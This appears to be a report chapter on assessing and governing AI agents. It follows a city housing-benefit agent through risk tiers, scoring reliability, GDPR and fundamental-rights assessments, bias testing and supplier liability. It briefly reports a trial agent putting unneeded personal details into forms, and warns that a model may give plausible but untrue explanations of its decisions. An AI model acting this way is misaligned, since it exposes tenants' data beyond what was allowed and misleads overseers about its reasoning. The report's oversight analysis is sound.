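A control can make a failure less likely or limit the damage it does. Khoo and colleagues recommend controls for each risk and rank them by importance. Under their scheme, every organisation must adopt the most basic controls and should adopt or adapt the standard ones. A third group is for high-risk systems. For malicious websites, they suggest measures such as filtering web content before it reaches the model. The housing office could filter uploaded documents in the same way, as well as limiting the agent's permissions and requiring human approvals.

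The team then scores the risks again with the controls in place. This residual risk is easy to underestimate. Khoo and colleagues point out that a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and that two capabilities may be more dangerous together than either is alone. IMDA says some risk will always remain and the organisation must decide whether it can tolerate it. IMDA sets no numerical limit, which is understandable for guidance that covers both meeting notes and payments, so the city must choose one.

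Suppose the council will accept no more than five wrong decisions a month that reach a household. The drafter, at one every four months, is well within the limit. The decider makes 250 errors a month, so controls would have to stop 245 of them, or 98%. The caseworkers caught 90% when they had about 25 drafts to read each day, and the city has no evidence that anyone could do better with 2,500. The city should therefore approve the drafter and reject the decider as proposed.

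The written decision should state the limit, the evidence, which official accepted the risk and who bears it. A company that accepts a risk to its own stock levels bears any loss itself, but the council would be accepting a risk on behalf of tenants, who may never have heard of the agent.

### Sorting actions and agents into tiers

Few organisations can repeat a full assessment for every small task, so many use risk tiers. Dayos, a business automation company, used them when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

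About 60% of tickets were in the lowest tier, which includes password resets and status enquiries. The agent handles these with the user's confirmation but without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, were in a middle tier, where the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems.

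Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The tiers are evidently practical, but their safety is harder to judge because the case study gives no error rates. The boundaries between tiers are also somewhat unclear. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so it could misread a ticket and send a risky job for automatic handling.

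Tiering by action could still make part of the city's plan workable. A wrong refusal can lead to a tenant losing their home, while a wrong renewal costs the city money that it may be able to recover, though recovering it can hurt the household too. The city could therefore consider letting the agent approve straightforward renewals while a caseworker decides every possible refusal. It would have to assess that version afresh, including whether caseworkers would have enough time to read all the possible refusals.

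According to IMDA, the drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency, based on its permissions, its access to data and the degree of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review by the company's technology architects and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building a system that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that system is in place. By default, agents built into other companies' software must stay within that software, which limits the residual risk from connections that nobody has fully tested.

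MSD's approach directs scarce expert time to the agents with the most freedom. But an agent with little freedom can still do serious harm, as the fraud-flagging software in the EU's draft guidelines shows. An organisation that copies MSD's levels therefore needs a separate check of each agent's legal class and the severity of the harm it could do.

### How reliable are the scores?

A risk tier is only as reliable as the scores used to assign it, and experts can disagree badly about those scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health questions, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers, was 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for likelihood.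 Anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement.

The psychiatrists agreed less on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about attention disorders, where the stakes were lower. Interviews suggested that they had different but coherent ideas of what a good answer was, so more training might not have helped much. Their severity and likelihood scores correlated at 0.91, which suggests that they were mostly recording one overall impression of danger. If housing officials did the same, a grid of severity against likelihood would look more informative than it was.

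Raters agree far more when they answer narrow, factual questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for agents, eight people each assessed 15 threats from a set of 25. They rated 21 technical characteristics of each threat, and the researchers calculated severity bands from their answers. These bands matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%. A stricter measure of agreement was 0.80, but with only 25 threats it was less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The technical subject probably helped too, since raters are less likely to disagree on principle about a software flaw than about suicide prevention.

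Even a small disagreement between assessors can matter. At Dayos, for example, a difference of one tier can determine whether a fix needs an engineer's approval. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from zero to three. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 96.7%. Many of the disagreements concerned controls that the documentation described but the assessors could not inspect directly.

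Automated scoring has similar weaknesses. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared the scores that three AI judges gave to 1,200 medical answers. Agreement on severity (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for categories with clear verbal cues, such as drug doses. It fell to 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which required clinical judgement.

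In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI judges rated the severity of agents' actions and matched the reference score more than 85% of the time. But all three underrated every case in which a later step made an earlier action worse. This matters for the housing agent because a misread payslip looks trivial until the agent uses the figure to stop a payment.

These findings suggest some inexpensive precautions. The city can ask officials whether the agent can stop a payment and how many days it would take to restore one, instead of asking them to rate severity from one to five. Two people can answer separately, using evidence they have inspected, and discuss any differences before agreeing on a score. They should also review whole sequences of actions, since reviewing each step separately can miss escalation.

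The city should also keep each person's original answers. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports a panel's scores for agent platforms, but not how far the panel agreed, which could not be calculated because the individual scores were not kept. Record-keeping is a wider problem. *ARCvisor* (2025), a paper on a tool for applying the ARC Framework, describes compliance based on improvised spreadsheets and manual audits as error-prone and inconsistent.

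*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes that organisations check an AI judge against experts before using its scores, with a stricter standard for high-risk cases. The psychiatrists' results show that this may be hard, because experts may disagree most about those cases.

### When an agent outgrows its tier

A reliable score can become wrong after approval. Khan and colleagues call this the "static guardrail problem", in which people assume that a system will stay responsible once an organisation has certified it as such. New permissions usually leave a record, but a change in how people use the agent may not.

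*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of software that advises doctors. If doctors come to trust it so much that they rarely override it, the software is making the decisions in practice, but the hospital still holds it to the standards for an adviser. The housing drafter could change in the same way if caseworkers began filing its drafts without reading them, even though its permissions, model and official tier stayed the same.

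Engin and Hand propose "dimensional governance" to catch such changes. An organisation would continuously track how much decision-making authority a system has, how independently it works, and how accountability is divided between people and machines. It could estimate authority from how often staff override the system, and independence from the share of decisions that need no approval. For accountability, it could measure how easily someone can trace and correct a decision.

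Oversight would change as the system approached certain thresholds. One is the point at which people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. The housing office would reach it somewhere between 25 and 2,500 cases a day. Fixed tiers can fail to reflect such a shift because they describe the system as it was at approval.

Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but hard to put into practice, because someone has to quantify each dimension and choose the thresholds. Engin and Hand accept that good measures will need extensive research, but reply that governments already rely on constructed measures such as GDP and inflation. However, national statistics offices maintain those figures, and a housing office has no comparable staff.

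Simple tiers are much easier to use. Developers know before they start which controls they will need, staff can remember the rules, and an auditor can check whether anyone broke them. Engin and Hand would keep tiers for this reason. Classes such as those in the EU AI Act would set the minimum requirements, and continuous measures would adjust oversight within each class.

That combination seems the most practical, provided that the organisation can count what it measures. Assessors would probably disagree about a score for "accountability" just as they do about a score for severity, but an organisation can count how often caseworkers change a draft. Even so, a falling override rate is as ambiguous as an empty correction log. If the outside auditor finds that errors are still getting through, the drafting agent has in effect begun making the decisions, and the city should assess it as a decision-maker.

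## Assessing privacy, fairness and fundamental rights

The council allows the housing agent up to five wrong decisions a month, regardless of which tenants they affect. If all five affected tenants with disabilities, the agent would stay within the limit, but the city might be breaking discrimination law. To catch a problem like that, an assessor has to start with the tenants and their rights, then examine how the agent's decisions affect those rights.

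### What a risk score can miss

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "recipient" for someone who experiences an AI's action but had no part in producing it. Tenants fit that description. They did not choose the agent, and they cannot take their application to another housing office. An organisation that scores its own risks tends to count its own losses, such as fraud, fines and bad publicity. By that measure, a wrong refusal can look almost harmless, because it saves the city a payment and the tenant may never appeal.

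Likelihood scores also deal poorly with effects that are certain. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), distinguishes risks, which may never materialise, from "critical impacts", which are sure to happen. Recording all of a person's communications affects their rights even if the recording is lawful and nobody leaks it. Similarly, an agent that reads applicants' bank statements intrudes on every household, even when it handles the case correctly. A lower error rate would not reduce that intrusion, so the city has to justify it or have the agent read less.

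Suppose an assessor considers only the bank statements. The applicant and any relatives or friends named in the transactions have a right to privacy. The intrusion is serious because statements can reveal an illness, a religion or a separation, and it is hard to reverse once another system has copied the details. The assessor would also ask whether the city needs the statements. A payslip might prove the applicant's income, or the tax office might be able to confirm that it is below the limit without giving the figure. If the city does need statements, the amount it reads must be proportionate to the purpose, which might justify three months of transactions but hardly three years. Tenants also need a remedy, which means a way to find out what the agent read, correct it and challenge what the city did with it.

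Risk scores and rights assessments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same agent. In a risk score, faster service for 49,000 households may outweigh delays for a few hundred, but it would not excuse discrimination against those few hundred. AEPD accepts that an organisation may analyse the two kinds of risk separately, but wants it to coordinate its responses, since a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. For instance, detailed logs help security staff trace an attack but can also become a form of surveillance.

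### The data protection impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. AEPD says that whether using an agent creates this duty depends on the task and the type of system. The version of the housing agent that decides renewals clearly needs an assessment, because the GDPR specifically requires one for systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. AEPD says an organisation that has already assessed a process should review that assessment when an agent takes over part of the work.

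The GDPR sets out the minimum contents:

1. a description of what the organisation will do with the data, and why
2. an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures that will address those risks

The organisation must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the regulator before it starts. The council therefore cannot accept a high residual risk to tenants' data on its own authority, as it could with a risk to its own budget.

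AEPD suggests beginning the description by imagining an office assistant or an outside agency doing the same job. The questions about purpose and data would be the same, and the assessor can then add whatever the agent changes. For example, a caseworker opens a tenant's file, uses it and closes it, while an agent may also send the contents to a model supplier, keep some of them in memory and copy them into several logs.

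Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing help with the rent would easily count as significant, since the AEPD says an effect can be significant if it changes someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

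The GDPR allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A tenant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so the city would probably need a law. Leaving every possible refusal to a caseworker would make compliance easier, but automated approvals would still have legal effects. Caseworkers would also have to decide renewals at a lower amount, because these are partly refusals.

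A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a caseworker signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent's note that a family "appears eligible" if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

The rules in the UK are somewhat looser. The law firm Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions. People still have a right to be told about important automated decisions, to contest them and to ask for a human to intervene. Those rights are of little use to a tenant who cannot learn the real reason for a refusal. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible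 explanation on request, but that the explanation need not be true. The city should therefore record the income figure, the document it came from and the rule that applied, and give them to the tenant.

### Purposes, data and memory

Three European regulators published their views on agents in 2026, and their main concerns overlap. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to cover anything an open-ended agent might do. For example, a purpose such as "supporting residents" would allow the housing agent to read almost any file the city holds, while "checking whether this household still qualifies for housing support" would rule most of them out.

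A narrow purpose lets an organisation apply data minimisation, the rule that it may use only the personal data it needs. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see, and to grant more access once it has proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents broad access from the start because context improves their work. The ICO is closer to the cautious group, and says an organisation must not give an agent information merely because it might be useful one day.

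The amount of data an agent uses also depends on how each step is designed. In an example from AEPD, an agent needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list and read everyone's name, or ask the organiser about that one person. AEPD would also limit the data passed between steps within a task, so that the step that checks an email's grammar doesn't receive the recipient's name.

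Agents can also infer sensitive data that nobody gave them. The ICO notes that this may include special category data, such as information about health or religion, even when the agent's task does not require it. The housing agent might conclude from regular payments to a clinic that a tenant is ill and treat the case differently. The city would need a legal basis for using that inference, or a technical control that prevents it.

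Memory makes both problems last longer. AEPD describes designs ranging from a single store, where the agent keeps everything and chooses what to retrieve, to memory that the organisation separates by process, case and user. With a single store, details from one tenant's file could surface in another's case, or someone could extract them through a clever series of questions. The ICO adds that one false item in memory can affect many later decisions. If the agent's memory wrongly records that an employer pays monthly when it pays weekly, the agent could miscalculate the income of every tenant who works there.

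Tenants' rights to see, correct and erase their data also apply to the agent's memory and logs, so the city has to know where each copy is. Shared components are easy to overlook. If one language model serves the housing, tax and school agents, its logs may come to hold more information about a family than any single department has. AEPD recommends that such a component record little or none of the content, and that each process keep its own record under its own rules. This preserves the evidence auditors need without putting it all in one place.

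In *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the national advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) see agents as a change of scale that weakens people's control over where their data goes. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the note lists persistent memory and access to outside data sources among the features that may affect how the GDPR's principles apply.

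Neither the French note nor the ICO's report is binding. *Agentic AI*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, points out that the note does not set regulatory expectations, and the ICO describes its report as "early thoughts". But purpose limitation and data minimisation are already law, and a regulator investigating an agent would apply them.

### An agent that filled in too much

One of the few practical tests of data minimisation used a task very close to the housing office's. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes a trial of computer-use agents that Google and three Singapore government agencies began in August 2025 and ran for about four months. One of the trial's three tasks was helping people apply for social assistance.

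The testers gave the agent both information the application required and information it did not, to see whether it could tell them apart. According to IMDA, it could not in "a significant number of cases" and put the extra personal details in the form. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent only occasionally asked a person to confirm before doing so. The agent also helped by noticing missing or inconsistent financial information and asking the user about it.

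The testers logged the agent's reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes judged the extra details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. IMDA suggests that this finding could lead to more specific instructions, though an agent may not always follow them. IMDA gives no percentage, so a city could not use the result to estimate how often its own agent would overshare.

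Another privacy problem was that the agent worked from screenshots, which can capture identification numbers, bank details or anything else on the page, whether or not the task needs them. The final form would therefore not show how much information the agent had collected during the task.

A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, avoids much of this by design. According to IMDA's case study, salaries, bank details and identity numbers stay inside a secure hardware environment that does the sensitive calculations. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problem, so it has no personal details to leak. The housing agent has to read payslips, so the city could not copy this design completely. But it could list the permitted fields for each form and have ordinary software reject anything else.

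### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Data protection law does not cover every harm an agent can cause. An agent could handle all data lawfully and still wrongly refuse a tenant's request. Article 27 of the EU AI Act therefore requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights in general, including equality, social assistance and access to justice. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and companies that provide public services, but also on organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. This duty is one of the rules for high-risk systems, so it will apply to the city from December 2027.

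The table shows the six elements of the assessment, with entries the city might write for the version of the agent that approves renewals and passes possible refusals to a caseworker.

| What the deployer must describe | Possible entry for the housing agent |
|---|---|
| The process that will use the system | Renewal of housing support, from reading documents to sending the decision |
| How long and how often it will run | Every working day, about 50,000 cases a month |
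| Who is likely to be affected | Tenants, their children and other people named in documents; tenants with disabilities or irregular incomes considered separately |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Late or reduced payments, rent arrears, eviction, exposure of health details |
| How people will oversee it | A caseworker decides every possible refusal or reduction |
| What will happen if harm occurs | Payments continue during an appeal, and a named official can suspend the agent |

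The city must complete this assessment before first use and send the results to the authority that supervises the AI market. It can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. In similar cases it may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the provider, though a provider is unlikely to know how the city's tenants live.

The deployer must update the assessment if any of the elements changes. One element is how often the system runs, so running it more often would require an update even though the agent's risk class stays the same.

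Article 27 is less demanding in other respects. It does not expressly require the deployer to show that the system is necessary. It leaves consultation with affected people to a recital, which is explanatory and not binding, so a city could fill in all six rows without speaking to a tenant.

### The Framework Convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty and a method that go further on consultation. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members,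 have ratified it. It then binds only the countries that have ratified it, so the city should check the Council of Europe's treaty register to see whether its own country has done so.

The convention requires states to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, identify and reduce risks to human rights throughout an AI system's life. States have more choice in how they deal with other companies. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and complain to a competent authority. The city would meet these duties through national law.

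HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, is a voluntary method for such an assessment. Its users first analyse the context to find out which rights are at stake and whether the system needs a full assessment. They then identify and involve the people affected. Next, they assess how serious each impact would be, how many people it would reach, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harm and provide remedies. They return to the earlier steps as the system or its surroundings change.

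The housing office may learn more from the conversations with tenants than from the severity ratings, which can be unreliable, as the psychiatrists' scores showed. For example, a tenants' adviser could tell officials that some cleaners and builders are paid in cash and have no payslips. The agent would probably mark their files as incomplete, and nobody testing it on tidy past files would notice.

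### Bias in what agents do

Language models are known to produce biased answers, and an agent can turn them into biased actions. IMDA gives the examples of choosing suppliers, awarding grants and hiring, and warns that an agent may also use its tools in a biased way. For example, the housing agent might approve two groups of tenants at the same rate but ask one group for extra documents twice as often. Testing only the final decisions would miss the extra weeks that group spent waiting.

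Fairness tests can miss bias that appears under more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several leading models to decide which job candidates to interview, then compared the results by the candidates' apparent race and gender. Simple instructions against bias had seemed to work in earlier tests. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by as much as 12%. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the reverse of the bias many testers would look for. They could also infer race or gender from clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

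These models made single decisions and did not work through a case with tools. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to agents, but the lesson about testing probably does. The city should test the housing agent with its real instructions and tools, and compare its actions instead of reading its explanations. For example, it could copy 1,000 past files, change only the names, and run both sets through the agent. Any difference in the documents requested, the checks run or the decisions made would come from the names or from random variation, and repeated runs would help separate the two.

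Companies often rely on human checkpoints to limit bias once agents are in use. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, according to IMDA's case study. Its agents show matching scores and the reasons for each ranking, and recruiters can override them. The company teaches recruiters that agents may misread unusual career paths, give less confident evaluations of candidates with little structured data, or miss aspects of how someone communicates in an interview.

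That training is more specific than a general warning to be careful, and it draws attention to people who could easily lose out, such as parents returning to work or recent immigrants. Its effect is uncertain because the case study gives no results for different groups. A recruiter who starts from a ranked list may never open the file of the candidate in 200th place. Recruiters' feedback can refine the system, but the system could also learn any biases they have. The case study also describes no way for a rejected candidate to challenge the ranking. As a further safeguard, AEPD suggests hiding personal details that human reviewers do not need and that could bias them.

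### Why a small pilot cannot establish fairness

Even a well-designed test may include too few people from a small group. If 4% of the city's applicants belong to a language minority, a pilot of 500 cases would include about 20 of them. Suppose the agent wrongly asks for more documents in 5% of cases generally, but in 10% of cases from this group. This mistake is less serious and more common than a wrong decision.

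The city would expect one such mistake among the 20 if the group were treated equally, and two if its error rate had doubled. That difference is too small to detect with any confidence. If the city waited for four mistakes before raising an alarm, to keep false alarms rare, it would detect the doubled rate only about one time in eight.

At 50,000 cases a month, the group would have about 2,000 members. The city would expect 100 mistakes at the normal rate of 5% and 200 if the rate doubled, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. It could usually detect even a rise to 6.5%. But if the rate had doubled, about 200 households would have received a wrong request by the end of that month.

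The citywide figures would not reveal the problem either. If the agent's rate of wrong decisions doubled from 0.5% to 1% for this group alone, the monthly total of wrong decisions would rise from 250 to 260, well within normal variation. To detect the change, the city has to count errors for each group separately.

An alarm set at 15 mistakes in 180 cases from the group would catch the doubled error rate about four times in five, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The pilot would take nine months to reach 180 cases, but the full service would take less than three working days. The city could run its first fairness check when each group reaches 180 cases, and have an auditor examine those files. If it checks many groups, it should expect some false alarms and investigate before concluding that the agent is biased.

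Before launch, assessors can conclude only that they found no clear evidence of unfairness in the pilot. The assessment needs repeating as volume grows, because more cases allow assessors to examine smaller groups and detect smaller differences. It also needs repeating when there is a new model, tool or group of applicants, since any of these may introduce a bias that earlier tests could not have found. AEPD warns that feedback between agents could spread biased decisions over thousands of runs before anyone notices.

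Fairness testing can conflict with privacy because the city must know who belongs to each group, and ethnicity and disability are sensitive data. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The outside auditor could hold the group data and give the housing office only the totals. The agent should never have access to the group data.

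### The paperwork objection

Sceptics expect these assessments to become paperwork. The organisation that wants the agent usually writes the assessment, often after it has chosen a supplier and spent money. A template makes it easy to copy answers from the last project, and requiring repeat assessments may only lead to more copying. An overworked housing office could spend its time on three overlapping documents instead of checking files.

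Amsterdam's experience supports both sides. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built a model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Officials tested it for bias, consulted outside experts and heard objections from a council that represents benefit recipients. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a pilot with live applications, the model was biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the project.

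The earlier assessments had not predicted that result, and a critic could fairly call them an expensive way to reach a decision the recipients' council had urged from the start. But the repeated test found a problem the first had missed, and the city acted on it before extending the system. The experience of one unusually committed city does not show that most assessments lead to changes.

Deployers can avoid some of the overlap because the AI Act lets them build on their data protection assessment, and HUDERIA's questions can guide both assessments. Outside scrutiny may also help, since the Act requires public bodies to enter a summary of both in an EU database, although a summary can omit unfavourable findings. The most useful safeguard is probably to decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. The housing office could state in its assessment that if 15 mistakes occur in a group's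 first 180 cases, caseworkers will take back that type of case for every tenant until the auditor has found the cause.

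## Assigning responsibility among developers, deployers and users

When mistakes in one group reach the alarm level, the housing office can return those cases to its caseworkers. The auditor may then trace the mistakes to a new version of the language model, which another company released and the city cannot inspect. The tenants need their payments restored and the fault fixed, which may be the work of different organisations.

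### The supply chain

An agent usually passes through several companies before it affects a tenant's rent. Reed and colleagues point out that none of these companies has a complete picture of the system. (Their "deployer" is the EU AI Act's "provider", and their "user" is the Act's "deployer".) The table shows how knowledge and control might be divided in the housing example.

| Party | In the housing example | What it knows | What it controls |
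|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's limitations and known failures, but not how the city uses it | Training, built-in safeguards and new versions |
| Provider | The supplier that built the agent | How the model, instructions and tools fit together | The agent's design, its choice of model and the first tests |
| Deployer | The housing office | The benefit rules and what a mistake costs a household, but little about the model | Permissions, volume, staffing and whether to use the agent at all |
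| User | A caseworker | Whatever the screen shows about one file | Whether to accept or correct one output |
| Affected person | A tenant | Their true income and circumstances | Very little, apart from an appeal |

The tenant could spot a misread payslip at once but has the least power to correct it, so appeals are a valuable source of information for everyone else.

Information about risks gets lost along the chain, partly because companies keep some of it confidential and may not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components interact. For example, a developer might train its model to summarise documents more briefly, while the supplier's instructions ask for a single income figure and the city accepts both weekly and monthly payslips. Each choice is reasonable, but together they could lead the agent to omit the pay period and get the income badly wrong.

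### Knowledge, control and blame

Regulators normally hold an organisation responsible for an activity because it knows the risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken three assumptions behind this approach: that an organisation can guard against risks in the technology it buys, that decisions are made by people whose competence others can judge, and that the organisation can explain a failure afterwards. An agent chooses its own route to a goal, may enlist other agents, and cannot reliably explain what it did.

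Careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against an organisation, which may discourage it from monitoring. A housing office's correction log, for instance, would be the first thing a tenant's lawyer asked for. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by being more lenient with organisations that find and report their own errors.

Herbosch (2025) concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI fits traditional liability law better than people tend to assume. The city's figures support that view for ordinary errors. The city cannot predict which households will get a wrong decision, but it expects about 250 such decisions a month, so it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The argument about lost knowledge is stronger for failures that nobody has measured, such as a sudden change in behaviour after a model update.

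Regulators have also refused to accept autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the way it recovered their supposed debts did serious long-term damage. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority dismissed this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results. In October 2026, the ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted by the consultant Mark Neely).

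### Do the proposed remedies work?

Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses an agent, but would also allow its suppliers to be regulated.

Contracts are one way to assign responsibility. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms that outsource work to ensure that the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. The same approach could work for agents, but suppliers are likely to resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict, and customers have to know which terms to ask for. A deployer such as a housing office also has less bargaining power than a bank, and usually has no regulator insisting on particular terms.

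Regulators could also supervise important suppliers directly. In UK finance, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit yearly self-assessments and take part in scenario tests. This regime would not help the housing office, whose supplier could fail without disturbing the financial system. A version for public services would need a different criterion, such as how many households depend on the same supplier.

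Direct supervision is also difficult because many suppliers are foreign, national rules may conflict, and regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what they receive. Reed and colleagues suggest that the big AI companies might have to analyse the system-wide risks themselves. This would use the best-informed staff, but it would also let the companies help define the dangers they are responsible for. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, which is a reason for some caution about this suggestion.

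One proposed standard is that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A court could apply this by asking experienced caseworkers what they would have done. But an agent that matched the caseworkers' error rate would meet the standard even if that rate were far above the council's limit on wrong decisions. It might also repeat one mistake for every tenant with a certain type of payslip, whereas caseworkers' mistakes would probably be more varied. The city therefore also needs that limit and its checks on separate groups.

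### Writing the duties down

The housing office can assign most duties without waiting for new laws. It should begin by naming one official as the agent's owner, with the authority to suspend the agent without asking the supplier. A committee can advise the owner, but it may be slow to act when payments go wrong.

IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities inside an organisation among decision-makers, the product team, the cybersecurity team and users.

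| Group | Written duties for the housing agent |
|---|---|
| Decision-makers: the council and the named owner | Set the permitted tasks and the limit on wrong decisions; accept or reject the residual risk; suspend the agent |
| Product team: the city's IT staff, working with the supplier | Maintain the agent's instructions; test each new model on past files before it handles live cases |
| Cybersecurity team | Restrict the agent's access; test for instructions hidden in documents; keep a copy of the logs outside the supplier's systems |
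| Users: caseworkers | Open the original document before refusing support; record every correction; report repeated mistakes |

A duty works best when it is assigned to a particular team, as PwC Singapore does with model updates. Otherwise, a supplier's notice of a new model might go to a city's purchasing department and stay there.

Caseworkers should not take the blame for problems they have no power to fix. Requiring them to open every payslip is fair only if the software displays the payslips and they have time to read them. Reed and colleagues likewise make the organisation responsible for using training and better procedures to prevent staff from simply approving whatever an AI suggests.

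The city's contract with its supplier should cover at least these points:

- The supplier keeps a record of the documents, figures, rules and model version behind each decision, and the city, its auditor and any regulator can obtain it.
- The supplier gives notice before changing the model, the agent's instructions or its tools, and lets the city test the new version and postpone it.
- The supplier reports incidents promptly, including faults that other customers have found, and helps to investigate them.
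- The supplier obtains matching commitments from the model's developer, or tells the city which ones it could not obtain.

The city should also check any cap on the supplier's liability. Suppose a faulty update caused 250 wrong refusals a month and each cost €800 to put right, including the missed support, late fees and staff time, for a total of €200,000 a month. If the cap were a year's fees of €400,000, losses would reach it after two months and the city would pay for any further losses itself.

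If a supplier still refuses to disclose enough, the city could test the agent on the city's past files, keep its own logs and limit the agent to work that staff or ordinary software can check, such as copying figures from payslips. The city should not let such an agent decide renewals. If the supplier will not give notice of model changes, a change could invalidate the test results without the city knowing, and the city should find another supplier or keep the work with caseworkers.

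### Existing duties in the United Kingdom

The FCA applies firms' existing duties to AI. Its Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, and its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, reports that no firm argued for changing the senior managers' model. Mills agrees that the regime still applies, but warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, says the regime and the Consumer Duty will both stay as they are, but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

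The FCA set out its expectations in November on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build an AI system or buy it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and how to control those risks in real time and under stress. This gives a firm a strong reason to insist on any information its supplier withholds, or to do without the agent, although it does not ensure that the supplier will provide the information.

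Responsibility is harder to assign when the user is a member of the public. Personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, carry out tasks for consumers. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement published on 30 October 2026 by the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, covers how existing laws apply to these products. When Muse launched in the UK in November, the competition regulator (CMA, 2026) added that personal agents come under the same consumer protection rules as any other product, so companies must describe them clearly and offer fair terms.

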